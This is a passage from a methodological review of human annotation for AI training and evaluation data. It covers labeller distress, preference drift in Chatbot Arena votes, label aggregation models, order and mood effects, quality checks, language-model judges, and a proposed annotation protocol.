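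Preference work can also be distressing, since some prompts describe abuse, violence or self-harm. *Locating Risk* (2025) suggests that people are getting more of the sensitive tasks as software takes over the routine ones. Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), which describes PTSD and substance dependency among such workers. OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

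Scale AI, which hires people to label data, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time. If the workers most upset by these topics stop, less affected workers will supply more of the labels. This would lower f, but it could also change whose values the labels represent.

None of these researchers compared workers' strain with the labels they produced.

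### Measured drift in preference labels

The clearest evidence of drift comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

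For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The site identified voters by network address, and the share also rose among votes from the same address, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase.

This shared shift barely affected the choice between answers. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. That is what we would expect if voters had begun to judge both answers more strictly. This is partly reassuring for reward models that learn from choices. However, if voters increasingly preferred answers that validate them, that would help the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others, so it could leave the stronger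 model's average share unchanged.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to rising standards as people got used to better models. They did not measure mood, but moods that last for days do not explain well a rise that continued for more than a year. Voters may also have asked harder questions in ways that the available records do not show, although adjusting for language, topic and several measures of difficulty hardly changed the result. An immediate contrast effect does not explain the drift well either, because seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters judge more harshly in the next.

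There is less evidence about drift within a session. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording preferences, with five annotators using each. It reported that quality declined less over long sessions with a new format than with the usual ones. Five people per format is too few for a reliable comparison, and a decline in quality doesn't show that choices moved in a particular direction.

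Inconsistent raters may lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined ratings of prompts' harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters who were less consistent on similar prompts gave scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this link, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also compared different people, so it does not show that anyone became more lenient under strain.

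Researchers have also developed training methods for preferences that change over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tested one by simulating drift, for example by gradually replacing one country's survey opinions with another's. Such tests can show that a method works under drift, but they don't measure how much drift real preference labels contain.

Chatbot Arena could provide a closer test of the strain hypothesis because the text of some conversations is public. Researchers could calculate the validation-to-redirection ratio for both answers in each comparison and check whether the same voters increasingly chose the more validating one. These voters are members of the public, not paid raters working under strain, so a change in their choices would more likely reflect changing tastes. Researchers would still learn how much such preferences can drift without unusual strain, which a company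 would need to know before attributing similar drift among its own raters to strain.

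## How many labels to collect, and from whom

Developers usually deal with inconsistent annotators by collecting several labels for each item and keeping the majority label or the average score. This removes independent errors but does much less to remove influences that several labels share, so it matters who gives the labels and when.

### What a majority vote removes

Much of the research on this practice starts from *Get Another Label?* by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008). In its simplest case, every label has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three labels is wrong if two or three of them are:

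P(majority of three wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

The probability that a single label is wrong, e, is estimated at 0.15 from the bilingual retest. If errors are independent, the majority is then wrong about 6% of the time with three labels, 2.7% with five and 1.2% with seven. If e is above one half, extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong. This happens with a borderline comment when the annotators' judgments all shift far enough in the same direction.

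The 0.15 measures how often an annotator departs from their own usual answer, so the 6% applies to one annotator who labels a comment three separate times, or to three annotators with the same usual answer. Developers more often want to know what most people in some population think. In that case, a majority vote is wrong if it differs from the population's majority, which can happen even when every annotator gives their usual answer.

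Suppose 60% of a population would usually call a comment hateful, and everyone has a 15% chance (e = 0.15) of giving the opposite of their usual label. A randomly chosen person then has a 57% chance of calling the comment hateful (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15).

| Labels | One annotator on separate occasions: wrong about their usual answer | Different annotators: wrong about the population's majority |
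|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 43% |
| 3 | 6% | 40% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 37% |
| 25 | about 0% | 24% |

Most of the error in the last column comes from which people happen to answer. Five perfectly consistent annotators would still get the population's view wrong 32% of the time. Asking one annotator five times would get it wrong 41% of the time, because it accurately measures the view of one person, who may be in the minority.

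Using an average e also overstates how much repeated labelling helps with borderline comments. For the earlier comment at 4.8, taking the majority of three labels lowers the chance of getting the less likely label only from 34% to 27%.

Collecting extra labels for uncertain items therefore makes sense. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random. Models averaged 73.7% accuracy when the extra labels were spread evenly, and 79.5% when they went to items about which both the existing labels and the model were uncertain. But the simulated errors were independent, and Sheng and colleagues expect real annotators to make correlated ones. If the extra labels for a borderline comment all come from the same afternoon, they may all be shifted in the same direction.

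### Twelve labels, three schedules

For scores, the error in an item's average has three parts:

variance of the average = σₐ²/A + σₒ²/N + σₛ²/S

Here σₐ² is the variance between annotators' usual scores for the item, σₒ² is the variance from occasion noise, and σₛ² is the variance from shared shifts. A is the number of different annotators, N is the number of labels, and S is the number of sessions, such as days, where a shared shift can change from one session to the next. The formula holds when the three influences are independent and the labels are spread evenly over annotators and sessions.

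Researchers often combine some of these terms. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), a paper on machine translation, uses a single term for annotator noise, which can include "annotator biases, preferences, and even mood". A single term is enough to calculate the error of independent labels, but researchers can't use it to tell whether adding annotators or adding days would reduce the error more.

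Suppose a developer can afford 12 labels per comment, and the standard deviations are 1.0 points between annotators, 0.5 for occasion noise and 0.4 for shared shifts. These values are invented, though the last two match the earlier examples. The typical error in the table is the square root of the total variance.

| Schedule | Annotators | Occasions | Shared shifts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
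| Twelve annotators, once each, on twelve different days | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.34 |
| Four annotators, each on the same three days | 0.250 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.57 |
| Twelve annotators in one afternoon | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.160 | 0.51 |

Using 12 annotators on 12 days gives the smallest error of any schedule of 12 labels, whatever the three variances are, because it makes every divisor as large as possible. However, it can't measure occasion noise, because nobody labels the same comment twice.

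Only the schedule with four annotators measures occasion noise, because it shows how much each person's score changes from day to day. If all four people's scores move together, that suggests a shared shift, although three days are too few to estimate its size well. The days need to be far enough apart for people to forget their answers. This schedule has the largest error if the aim is to learn what a population thinks. If the developer only wants the considered view of those four people, for example because they are a panel of trained experts, the annotator term drops out of the error and the typical error falls to 0.27.

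Averaging labels collected in one afternoon does not reduce the annotators' shared shift, and the shift cannot be detected from those labels alone. A developer who calculated the standard error from the spread of the twelve scores would get about 0.32, but the true figure is 0.51. With the annotators spread over twelve days, the same calculation gives the correct 0.34, so the single afternoon would wrongly appear more precise. Even with 120 annotators in one afternoon, the typical error would be 0.41.

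A developer can combine the first two schedules with only a small increase in error. With 1,000 comments and 12,000 labels, using 1,000 labels for repeats leaves 11 for each comment. The typical error rises from 0.34 to 0.36, and the repeats measure intra-annotator agreement to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few annotators supply most of them.

The formula treats each item separately, so it doesn't distinguish a mood from a lapse of attention. The difference matters for dataset-wide figures, such as the share of comments that are offensive, because a lapse affects one label while a mood can affect every label in a sitting. Suppose ten annotators each score 1,000 comments in one sitting, and the occasion noise of 0.5 combines moods, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and lapses, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Lapses then add an error of 0.004 to the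 overall average, while moods add 0.095. Scoring more comments in the same sittings would reduce only the error from lapses.

### How many labels an evaluation needs

Many datasets have three to five labels per item. Recent studies that measured the reliability of subjective ratings suggest that this is often too few. They typically use the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable an average becomes as more people contribute to it:

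reliability of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, cites an earlier dataset in which ρ was 0.39 for creativity, which gives eight ratings a reliability of 0.84. *PainterBench* plans to collect 12 ratings per drawing. *SCRIBE* (2026), which has people rate aspects of meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would require about 14 raters for items shown out of context and 25 to 29 for items shown in context.

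Ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph are even noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that even a perfect model would correlate at only 0.37 with a single person's ratings, 0.78 with the average of ten people's, and 0.87 with the average of twenty.

If two people's labels for a tweet correlate at 0.4, as assumed for the batches of 50, the average of five labels has a reliability of 0.77, and reaching 0.90 takes 14 labels. A high reliability, like a high kappa, doesn't rule out a shift that the annotators share.

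Evaluations usually compare two models, so they need enough labels to tell which is better. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues studied this with a simulator fitted to real datasets. It generates human responses, a model that matches them as well as possible, and a slightly worse model, then checks whether a statistical test can tell the models apart. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 responses per item when it measured average error.

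Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to categorical labels. In every dataset, 1,000 total labels or fewer were enough for at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding items usually helps to match the majority vote, while adding annotators per item helps to capture the range of opinion.

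Both simulations treated labels of different items as unrelated, even though one annotator normally labels many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same people had labelled social media comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

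This fivefold increase is approximate. The study tried only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. The method could also draw the same comment more than once within a batch, which left fewer distinct comments and probably accounts for part of the increase. The rest could come from lasting differences between annotators or from moods that affected a whole batch. Annotators averaged about 31 labels each, or roughly a batch and a half, so the data can hardly distinguish a strict person from an ordinary person in a strict mood.

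With too few annotators, adding items may not help. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Sadab and Sakhawat had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. A conventional analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the analysis treated the three people as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. Removing one person could also change which model came first.

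Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and that three could never reach it, however many sentences they rated. Even 27 may be too few, because the models differed by less than the annotators' disagreement alone would typically produce, so the true differences could be close to zero. Each person rated each answer only once, so a mood that lasted through the work would look like a lasting difference between annotators.

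### Models that estimate each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. The best-known alternative, from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct answers. The model assumes that every item has one true category and that, given that category, the annotators' labels are independent. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, such as a 90% chance of calling a hateful comment "hateful" and a 20% chance of calling a harmless one "hateful".

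The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, and estimates each annotator's table from those answers. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

Suppose half of all comments are hateful, one annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first says "hateful" and the others say "not hateful", the odds that the comment is hateful are:

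(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The model overrules the majority because the first annotator is so much more accurate.

But the model gives each annotator a single table for the whole dataset, as *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) points out. If an annotator is right 95% of the time in one sitting and 75% in another, the model uses an accuracy of about 85% for both, so each label shifts the odds by a factor of 5.7. The correct factors are 19 for the first sitting and 3 for the second, so the model gives too little weight to labels from the first and too much to labels from the second.

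The data in the 1979 paper could have revealed such changes. Anaesthetists assessed the health of 45 patients from standard forms, and one of them assessed the forms three times, several weeks apart (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). Neither the 1979 analysis nor the 2023 one models the effect of time.

It is unclear how much crowd workers' accuracy changes over time. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that workers' accuracy stayed almost constant throughout the time they worked on three kinds of image task. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) reports that a worker's accuracy on one set of tasks could differ from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Two very active workers also had similar accuracy from one set to the next, which suggests that they had good and bad stretches,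 although neighbouring sets may have been similarly difficult. Both papers' findings can be true because a worker's long-term average can stay flat while their accuracy rises and falls from day to day.

Several models allow for such changes:

- Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, let the quality of a worker's labels vary with their attention, and estimate the correct answers and the workers' quality together.
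- *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) combines sources of labels whose accuracy drifts. Its main analysis concerns changes in the items, but it can also allow for changes in how a source labels them.
- *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses a person's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether they or a model should handle the next item. It was partly a response to nine annotators who passed attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. The experiment on hate speech used simulated changes in accuracy.

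These methods mainly address changes in accuracy rather than in harshness. Estimating a separate Dawid–Skene table for each sitting could detect a change in harshness, since the table records the two directions of error separately. But each sitting has few labels, and an error rate of 15% estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of about eight percentage points, even if the correct answers are known. Pullin and colleagues describe a version of the model that makes individual estimates steadier by sharing information between annotators, and information could be shared between one annotator's sittings in the same way.

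Even that would not correct a shared shift. The model estimates the true category from the labels, so if every annotator became harsher on the same day, it would rate the comments as more hateful.

### Minority views and passing moods

Many researchers object to reducing disagreement to one answer. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that a majority vote removes genuine disagreement and marginalises minority views. The Dawid–Skene model can make this worse, because it treats annotators who consistently disagree with the majority as inaccurate and gives their labels less weight.

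Experts can also disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated chatbot responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks rather than random error, so averaging the ratings could produce a compromise that none of the experts would defend.

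Belay and colleagues propose grouping annotators who tend to agree with each other and keeping one label per group. Across 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models trained this way did better than models trained on majority labels or on each annotator separately. But the tests scored the models against majority labels, so they don't show that the models represent minority views better. Some groups may also reflect passing moods rather than lasting perspectives. For example, several annotators who labeled the same comments on the same afternoon, all in a bad mood, could end up in one group.

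Keeping every label has a similar problem, because it preserves occasion noise along with real disagreement. Suppose 10% of annotators would usually call a comment hateful, and everyone has an e of 0.15. About 22% of the labels will then be "hateful", but only 39% of those will come from annotators in that 10%. The rest will come from people who would probably give a different answer next week. If an annotator says "hateful" on two separate occasions, the chance that it is their usual answer rises to 78%.

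Researchers don't have to repeat every item to correct for this. Once a sample of repeats has given them an estimate of e, they can estimate the share of people who usually choose a label:

usual share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the comment above, this is (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 10%. The correction estimates how common a view is but doesn't identify who holds it. It also needs an e that suits the comment, because if only 5% of annotators call a friendly greeting hateful, an e of 0.15 gives a share below zero. The repeated items should include both clear and borderline comments so researchers can estimate e separately for each kind.

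## Quality controls and task design

Collecting more labels does not remove a shift that annotators share, so developers also try to prevent or detect unreliable labels during annotation. Most of the usual controls detect carelessness, and few could detect an attentive annotator becoming harsher.

### Attention checks and known answers

An attention check tells annotators which label to choose, which shows whether they are reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) asked people to judge posts about well-being, included three checks in every 30 posts, and dropped the labels of anyone who failed two. On a task with only two labels, someone clicking at random would fail at least two of three checks only half the time, so such a task needs more checks.

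A known-answer question looks like any other item, but its label is beyond serious dispute. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment during an uprising in Bangladesh, used known-answer questions at a rate of 2%. The researchers paused and retrained annotators whose agreement fell too low, then reviewed the affected batches. At that rate, an annotator who began to get one in four known-answer questions wrong would label about 200 comments, on average, before missing one. All 14 annotators worked under the same rules, so the study can't show how much the rules improved the labels.

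Passing known-answer checks does not show that an annotator's judgement is stable. In the bilingual hate speech retest, six of 28 annotators failed at least one check, but agreement was similar whether or not Abercrombie and colleagues included them. The 22 who passed still changed about a quarter of their labels, and one of them repeated only 20% of theirs. The check comments were clear examples of hate speech, so an annotator who marked everything as hateful would have passed every check. Known-answer questions should therefore also include harmless comments.

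Even a good mix of known-answer questions would miss most effects of mood, because these questions are chosen to have clear answers, and a small shift in an annotator's judgment mainly changes labels for items near the cut-off.

Some developers also remove annotators who disagree with everyone else. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, excluded a candidate who passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). This person may have been careless or may have held an unusual view. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters of this kind on fairly subjective tasks and found that they can remove people with minority opinions instead of spammers. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the range of opinion without identifying spammers any better.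 Repeated items would help distinguish the two groups, because someone who disagrees with others but gives the same answers twice probably isn't clicking at random.

Annotators may also hand the work to a chatbot, whose answers reveal little about the annotator's own judgement. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test of a detector made by Prolific, the website that supplied annotators for several of the hate speech studies. The detector identified all 125 surveys that chatbots completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. The study's lead author works for Prolific. The result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about only a few difficult comments.

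### Two recommendations about order

Beck and colleagues recommend showing items in random order until researchers understand what causes order effects. They note that developers often order items to suit the model, as in active learning, where software chooses which items people label next. Shen and colleagues warn that random order can still bias labels, and suggest using several orders and giving each one to several annotators.

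These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because "random order" can mean one shuffle for everyone or a new shuffle for each person. The tweets in Beck's study were in random order, but all 15 annotators of a batch saw them in the same order. Shen's warning applies most strongly to that design.

Suppose comment A is hostile, B is borderline, and C is friendly. Assume B gets its usual score of 4.8 when it comes first, 0.4 more right after A, and 0.4 less right after C.

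| Design | Average score for B | What researchers can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle for everyone, which happens to be A, B, C | 5.2 | Agreement among annotators, but not A's influence on B |
| A new shuffle for each annotator | 4.8 in the long run | B's usual score, and the average influence of the previous comment |
| Half the annotators see A, B, C and half see C, B, A | 5.2 and 4.4 | The effect of these two orders, and how much people differ within one order |

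Randomly shuffling a batch of 50 comments puts comment A directly before comment B in only one shuffle out of 50, on average. New shuffles therefore work well for measuring an average influence across many comments, but not for studying one particular sequence. Fixed orders are better for that, but using only a few may leave some comments with unusually hostile or friendly neighbours.

Either design needs more than a few annotators. If annotators' usual scores for B have a standard deviation of 1.0 and occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a study needs about 31 annotators per order to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5.2 and 4.4.

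For the main labels, it is better to shuffle the items separately for each annotator, which also spreads any drift evenly over the items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that drift then raises or lowers the rate for every group of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves.

Developers can also balance the order of items with a Williams square, in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly after each of the others. With four comments, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) compared this design with random shuffles in simulations of language models judging six items. Balancing raised the chance of identifying the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for one simulated model and made no detectable difference for the other.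 The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows, so it would probably be negligible for batches of 50 comments.

### Breaks and shorter batches

Shen's annotators had a 30-second break after each set of faces, which was meant to keep one set from influencing the next. Everyone had the break, so the experiment can't show whether it worked. The podcast ratings had near-zero bias after gaps of more than two minutes, but this doesn't show that breaks help either. None of the experiments described here compared labels with and without a break.

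The tweets labelled in batches of 50 give a rough upper limit on one benefit of shorter batches. If the decline in hate speech labels is real, is linear and resets after each break, the rate of these labels averages 1.4 percentage points below its starting level in a batch of 50 and 0.3 points below it in a batch of ten. Batches of ten would therefore recover about one point. Shorter batches might also have a drawback, because the influence of the previous item on translation ratings was strongest early in a batch.

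Spreading the work over several days helps more clearly. In the earlier example, ten annotators each scored 1,000 comments in one sitting. If they had worked on five days with unrelated moods instead, the error from moods would have fallen from 0.095 to 0.042.

### Repeated anchor items

Anchor items are comments that the developer repeats throughout a project. Unlike known-answer questions, they should be borderline, because they are used to detect changes in the labels rather than to mark labels right or wrong.

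Anchors can't reveal one person's mood on one day. If an annotator marks ten anchors on which annotators split evenly, chance typically moves the share marked "offensive" by 16 percentage points. With 200 annotators on each of two days, each marking ten, chance typically moves the difference between the days by only about 1.6 points, so a shared shift of four points would usually be noticeable. Annotators who recognise an anchor may repeat their old answer, which would hide a shift. Developers can avoid this by showing each anchor to different people each day and waiting weeks before showing it to anyone again.

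A changed label does not show which answer the annotator now thinks is right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* analyses a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A typical annotator rejected an estimated 7% of their own labels (confidence interval 2% to 21%). A similar review could identify offensiveness labels that annotators no longer agree with, although their mood during the review could also affect their answers.

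### Asking about mood

Asking annotators a single question before each batch, such as "How do you feel right now?", would let researchers compare the same person's labels in good and bad moods. None of the studies described here has shown that asking about mood improves labels.

The question may also reduce the effect of mood by making annotators notice where their mood comes from. That would be useful but make the effect harder to detect. Researchers can test for this by asking the question before a random half of the batches and comparing the labels from the two halves.

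Excluding annotators who report a bad mood would be hard to justify. Suppose 23% of annotators are in a bad mood, as in Qiu's study, and that a bad mood has the average effect of induced disgust. Removing them would change the share of "offensive" labels for an evenly divided comment by one percentage point and increase that share's standard error by 14%. The direction of the correction is also uncertain, because guilt and envy had opposite effects on moral judgement and people in a good mood may be biased too.

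Excluding annotators for bad moods would also penalise people with depression and anyone upset by hatred directed at their own group. The dataset would lose labels from some of the people best placed to recognise that hatred. Repeated mood reports can reveal much about someone's mental health, and annotators have little power to refuse a client who asks for them. If people lost work for reporting a bad mood, they would soon learn to report a good one, and the reports would be useless even for research.

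### Comparing comments with each other

In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees several comments, usually four, and picks the most and the least offensive. With four comments, those two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons. A comment's score is the share of times people picked it as the most offensive minus the share of times they picked it as the least.

A mood that makes every comment seem equally worse does not change how an annotator ranks them. If four comments have scores of 3.0, 4.8, 5.1 and 8.0, and the cut-off for "offensive" is 5.0, adding 0.4 to each pushes the second over the cut-off but leaves their order the same. But if mood mostly affects vague comments, it could change the order.

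Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that best-worst scaling produced more reliable scores than a nine-point scale from the same number of annotations, though their items were words and phrases. The drift in Chatbot Arena votes barely affected which answer voters preferred, which is indirect evidence that a shared shift has little effect on comparisons. None of the experiments described here tested best-worst scaling after inducing a mood.

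A ranking shows which comments are worse than others but not where "offensive" begins. Moderators need that cut-off, so somebody still has to make an absolute judgement to set it.

### Detailed guidelines

Good guidelines give annotators something other than their feelings to rely on. In *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 36 annotators followed extensive guidelines to label 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Before starting, they practised on sets of 100 posts until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7. In the main task, three annotators labelled each tweet, and all three agreed 93.4% of the time.

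Most of that agreement was on harmless tweets, since fewer than 2% were hateful in any language or country. Three people who each labeled a random 95% of tweets "neutral" would all choose that label for about 86% of them. Tonneau and colleagues also had no comparison group working without guidelines, so the benefit of the guidelines is unknown.

The practice posts came from existing hate speech datasets, where hateful posts are usually much more common than on Twitter. Annotators who move from these posts to ordinary tweets might start flagging more borderline ones, even if the guidelines stay the same, as the students in Levari's study did when unethical proposals became rare. Practising on a typical sample of tweets would reduce this risk, but it would give annotators fewer difficult examples to discuss.

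### Language models as labellers

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, and these models also show order effects. Li and Ding had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6% of proposals that came right after one it had accepted and 73.0% of those that came right after one it had rejected.

At most about 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise without one proposal affecting how the next is judged. Each proposal appeared once per batch, so accepting a good one left fewer good ones to come. When Li and Ding adjusted for the quality of each proposal, all three models were still less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another, which resembles a contrast effect.

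The models' strictness also varied from batch to batch, much as a person's might from day to day. If a model would accept a proposal half the time in an average batch, the chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter would be about 25% for GPT-5.4-mini and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These were all small models, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

Other influences depend on how researchers set up the task:

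- Reiter and colleagues found that models' labels for tweets were very consistent when they repeated the same setup (median kappa 0.91) but less so when they changed it (0.76). Asking for both labels together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7, so tests on people can't predict how models will respond.
- *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two business descriptions affected all three models it tested.
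- In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), order effects differed between models, but every model favoured a text more after learning that other readers had endorsed it.
- *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that an earlier judge's score compromises the independence of a model's own.

Emotional wording can also affect ratings. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to descriptions of questionable behaviour. Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the average rating from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, by 1.21 points, and negative emotions lowered it by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the changes were only +0.12 and −0.24. Four people who rated 100 of the situations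 gave slightly higher ratings with either kind of emotion.

The emotion belonged to the person whose behaviour the models were judging, so this is not a test of incidental affect. Remorse is relevant to how people judge an offence, and it raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion. None of the results above comes from a closer test, which would put hostile or friendly text earlier in the prompt and leave the comment unchanged.

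Unlike human annotators, a model can label each comment in a fresh prompt, so that earlier comments don't influence the label. The instructions still influence it, so Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable setups and recording the model version, prompt, batch size, temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and date.

### A protocol for one dataset

Suppose a developer wants 12 labels of "offensive" or "not offensive" for each of 2,000 comments. In the protocol below, 200 annotators each do five sittings, a week apart. Every sitting has 30 comments: 24 new ones, four borderline anchors and two with known answers.

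| Step | Purpose | Records to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines with difficult examples, test them in a pilot, then leave them unchanged | Settles what "offensive" means and supplies the anchors and known answers | Guidelines, pilot labels and any later changes |
| Shuffle the comments separately for each annotator, and show each with the post it answers | Spreads the influence of position and neighbours while keeping the context | The position of every comment in every sitting |
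| Put one anchor straight after the two known-answer comments, choosing at random whether both are hostile or both friendly | Measures whether earlier comments shift the next label | Which pair came before the anchor |
| Review anyone who misses three of the ten known answers | Finds carelessness | All results, with doubtful labels marked instead of deleted |
| Rotate the anchors so that different people label each one every week | Detects shared shifts | Anchor labels by week |
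| In the fifth sitting, repeat the anchors and known answers from the first | Measures intra-annotator agreement on borderline and clear comments | Both labels for each repeat |
| Ask an optional mood question before a random half of the sittings, with no effect on pay or access to work | Tests whether mood is linked to labels and whether asking changes them | Where the question appeared, and answers in broad groups if annotators consent |
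| Let annotators pause or stop at any time without losing pay for finished work | Limits distress, with no proven effect on labels | Length of sittings and pauses |
| Have annotators compare the 200 most divided comments in groups of four | Gives a ranking that uniform harshness cannot change | Every group and choice |

Annotators should not see each other's labels, and random codes should replace their account names in the published data. The documentation should list each control separately. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of papers on language processing, combines attention checks, known-answer questions, repeated items and the removal of annotators into one yes-or-no category, although they detect different problems.

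An annotator clicking at random would miss at least three of ten known answers about 95% of the time, while a careful annotator with a 2% error rate would do so less than 0.1% of the time. The repeated anchors would measure how often annotators give the same borderline comment the same label, to within about three percentage points.

The protocol would be less sensitive to other influences. If anchors are evenly divided and labels are otherwise independent, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between anchors that follow hostile comments and anchors that follow friendly ones. Nine points is half the contrast effect in the 2022 tweet experiment. Under the same assumptions, the protocol would have the same chance of detecting a shared shift of about seven points between two weeks.

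If annotators answered every mood question and 23% of the answers were unpleasant, researchers could also use the anchors to detect a mood effect of about seven points. They would probably miss a four-point effect, the size that the disgust experiments suggest, so they would need to combine several datasets that used the same question.
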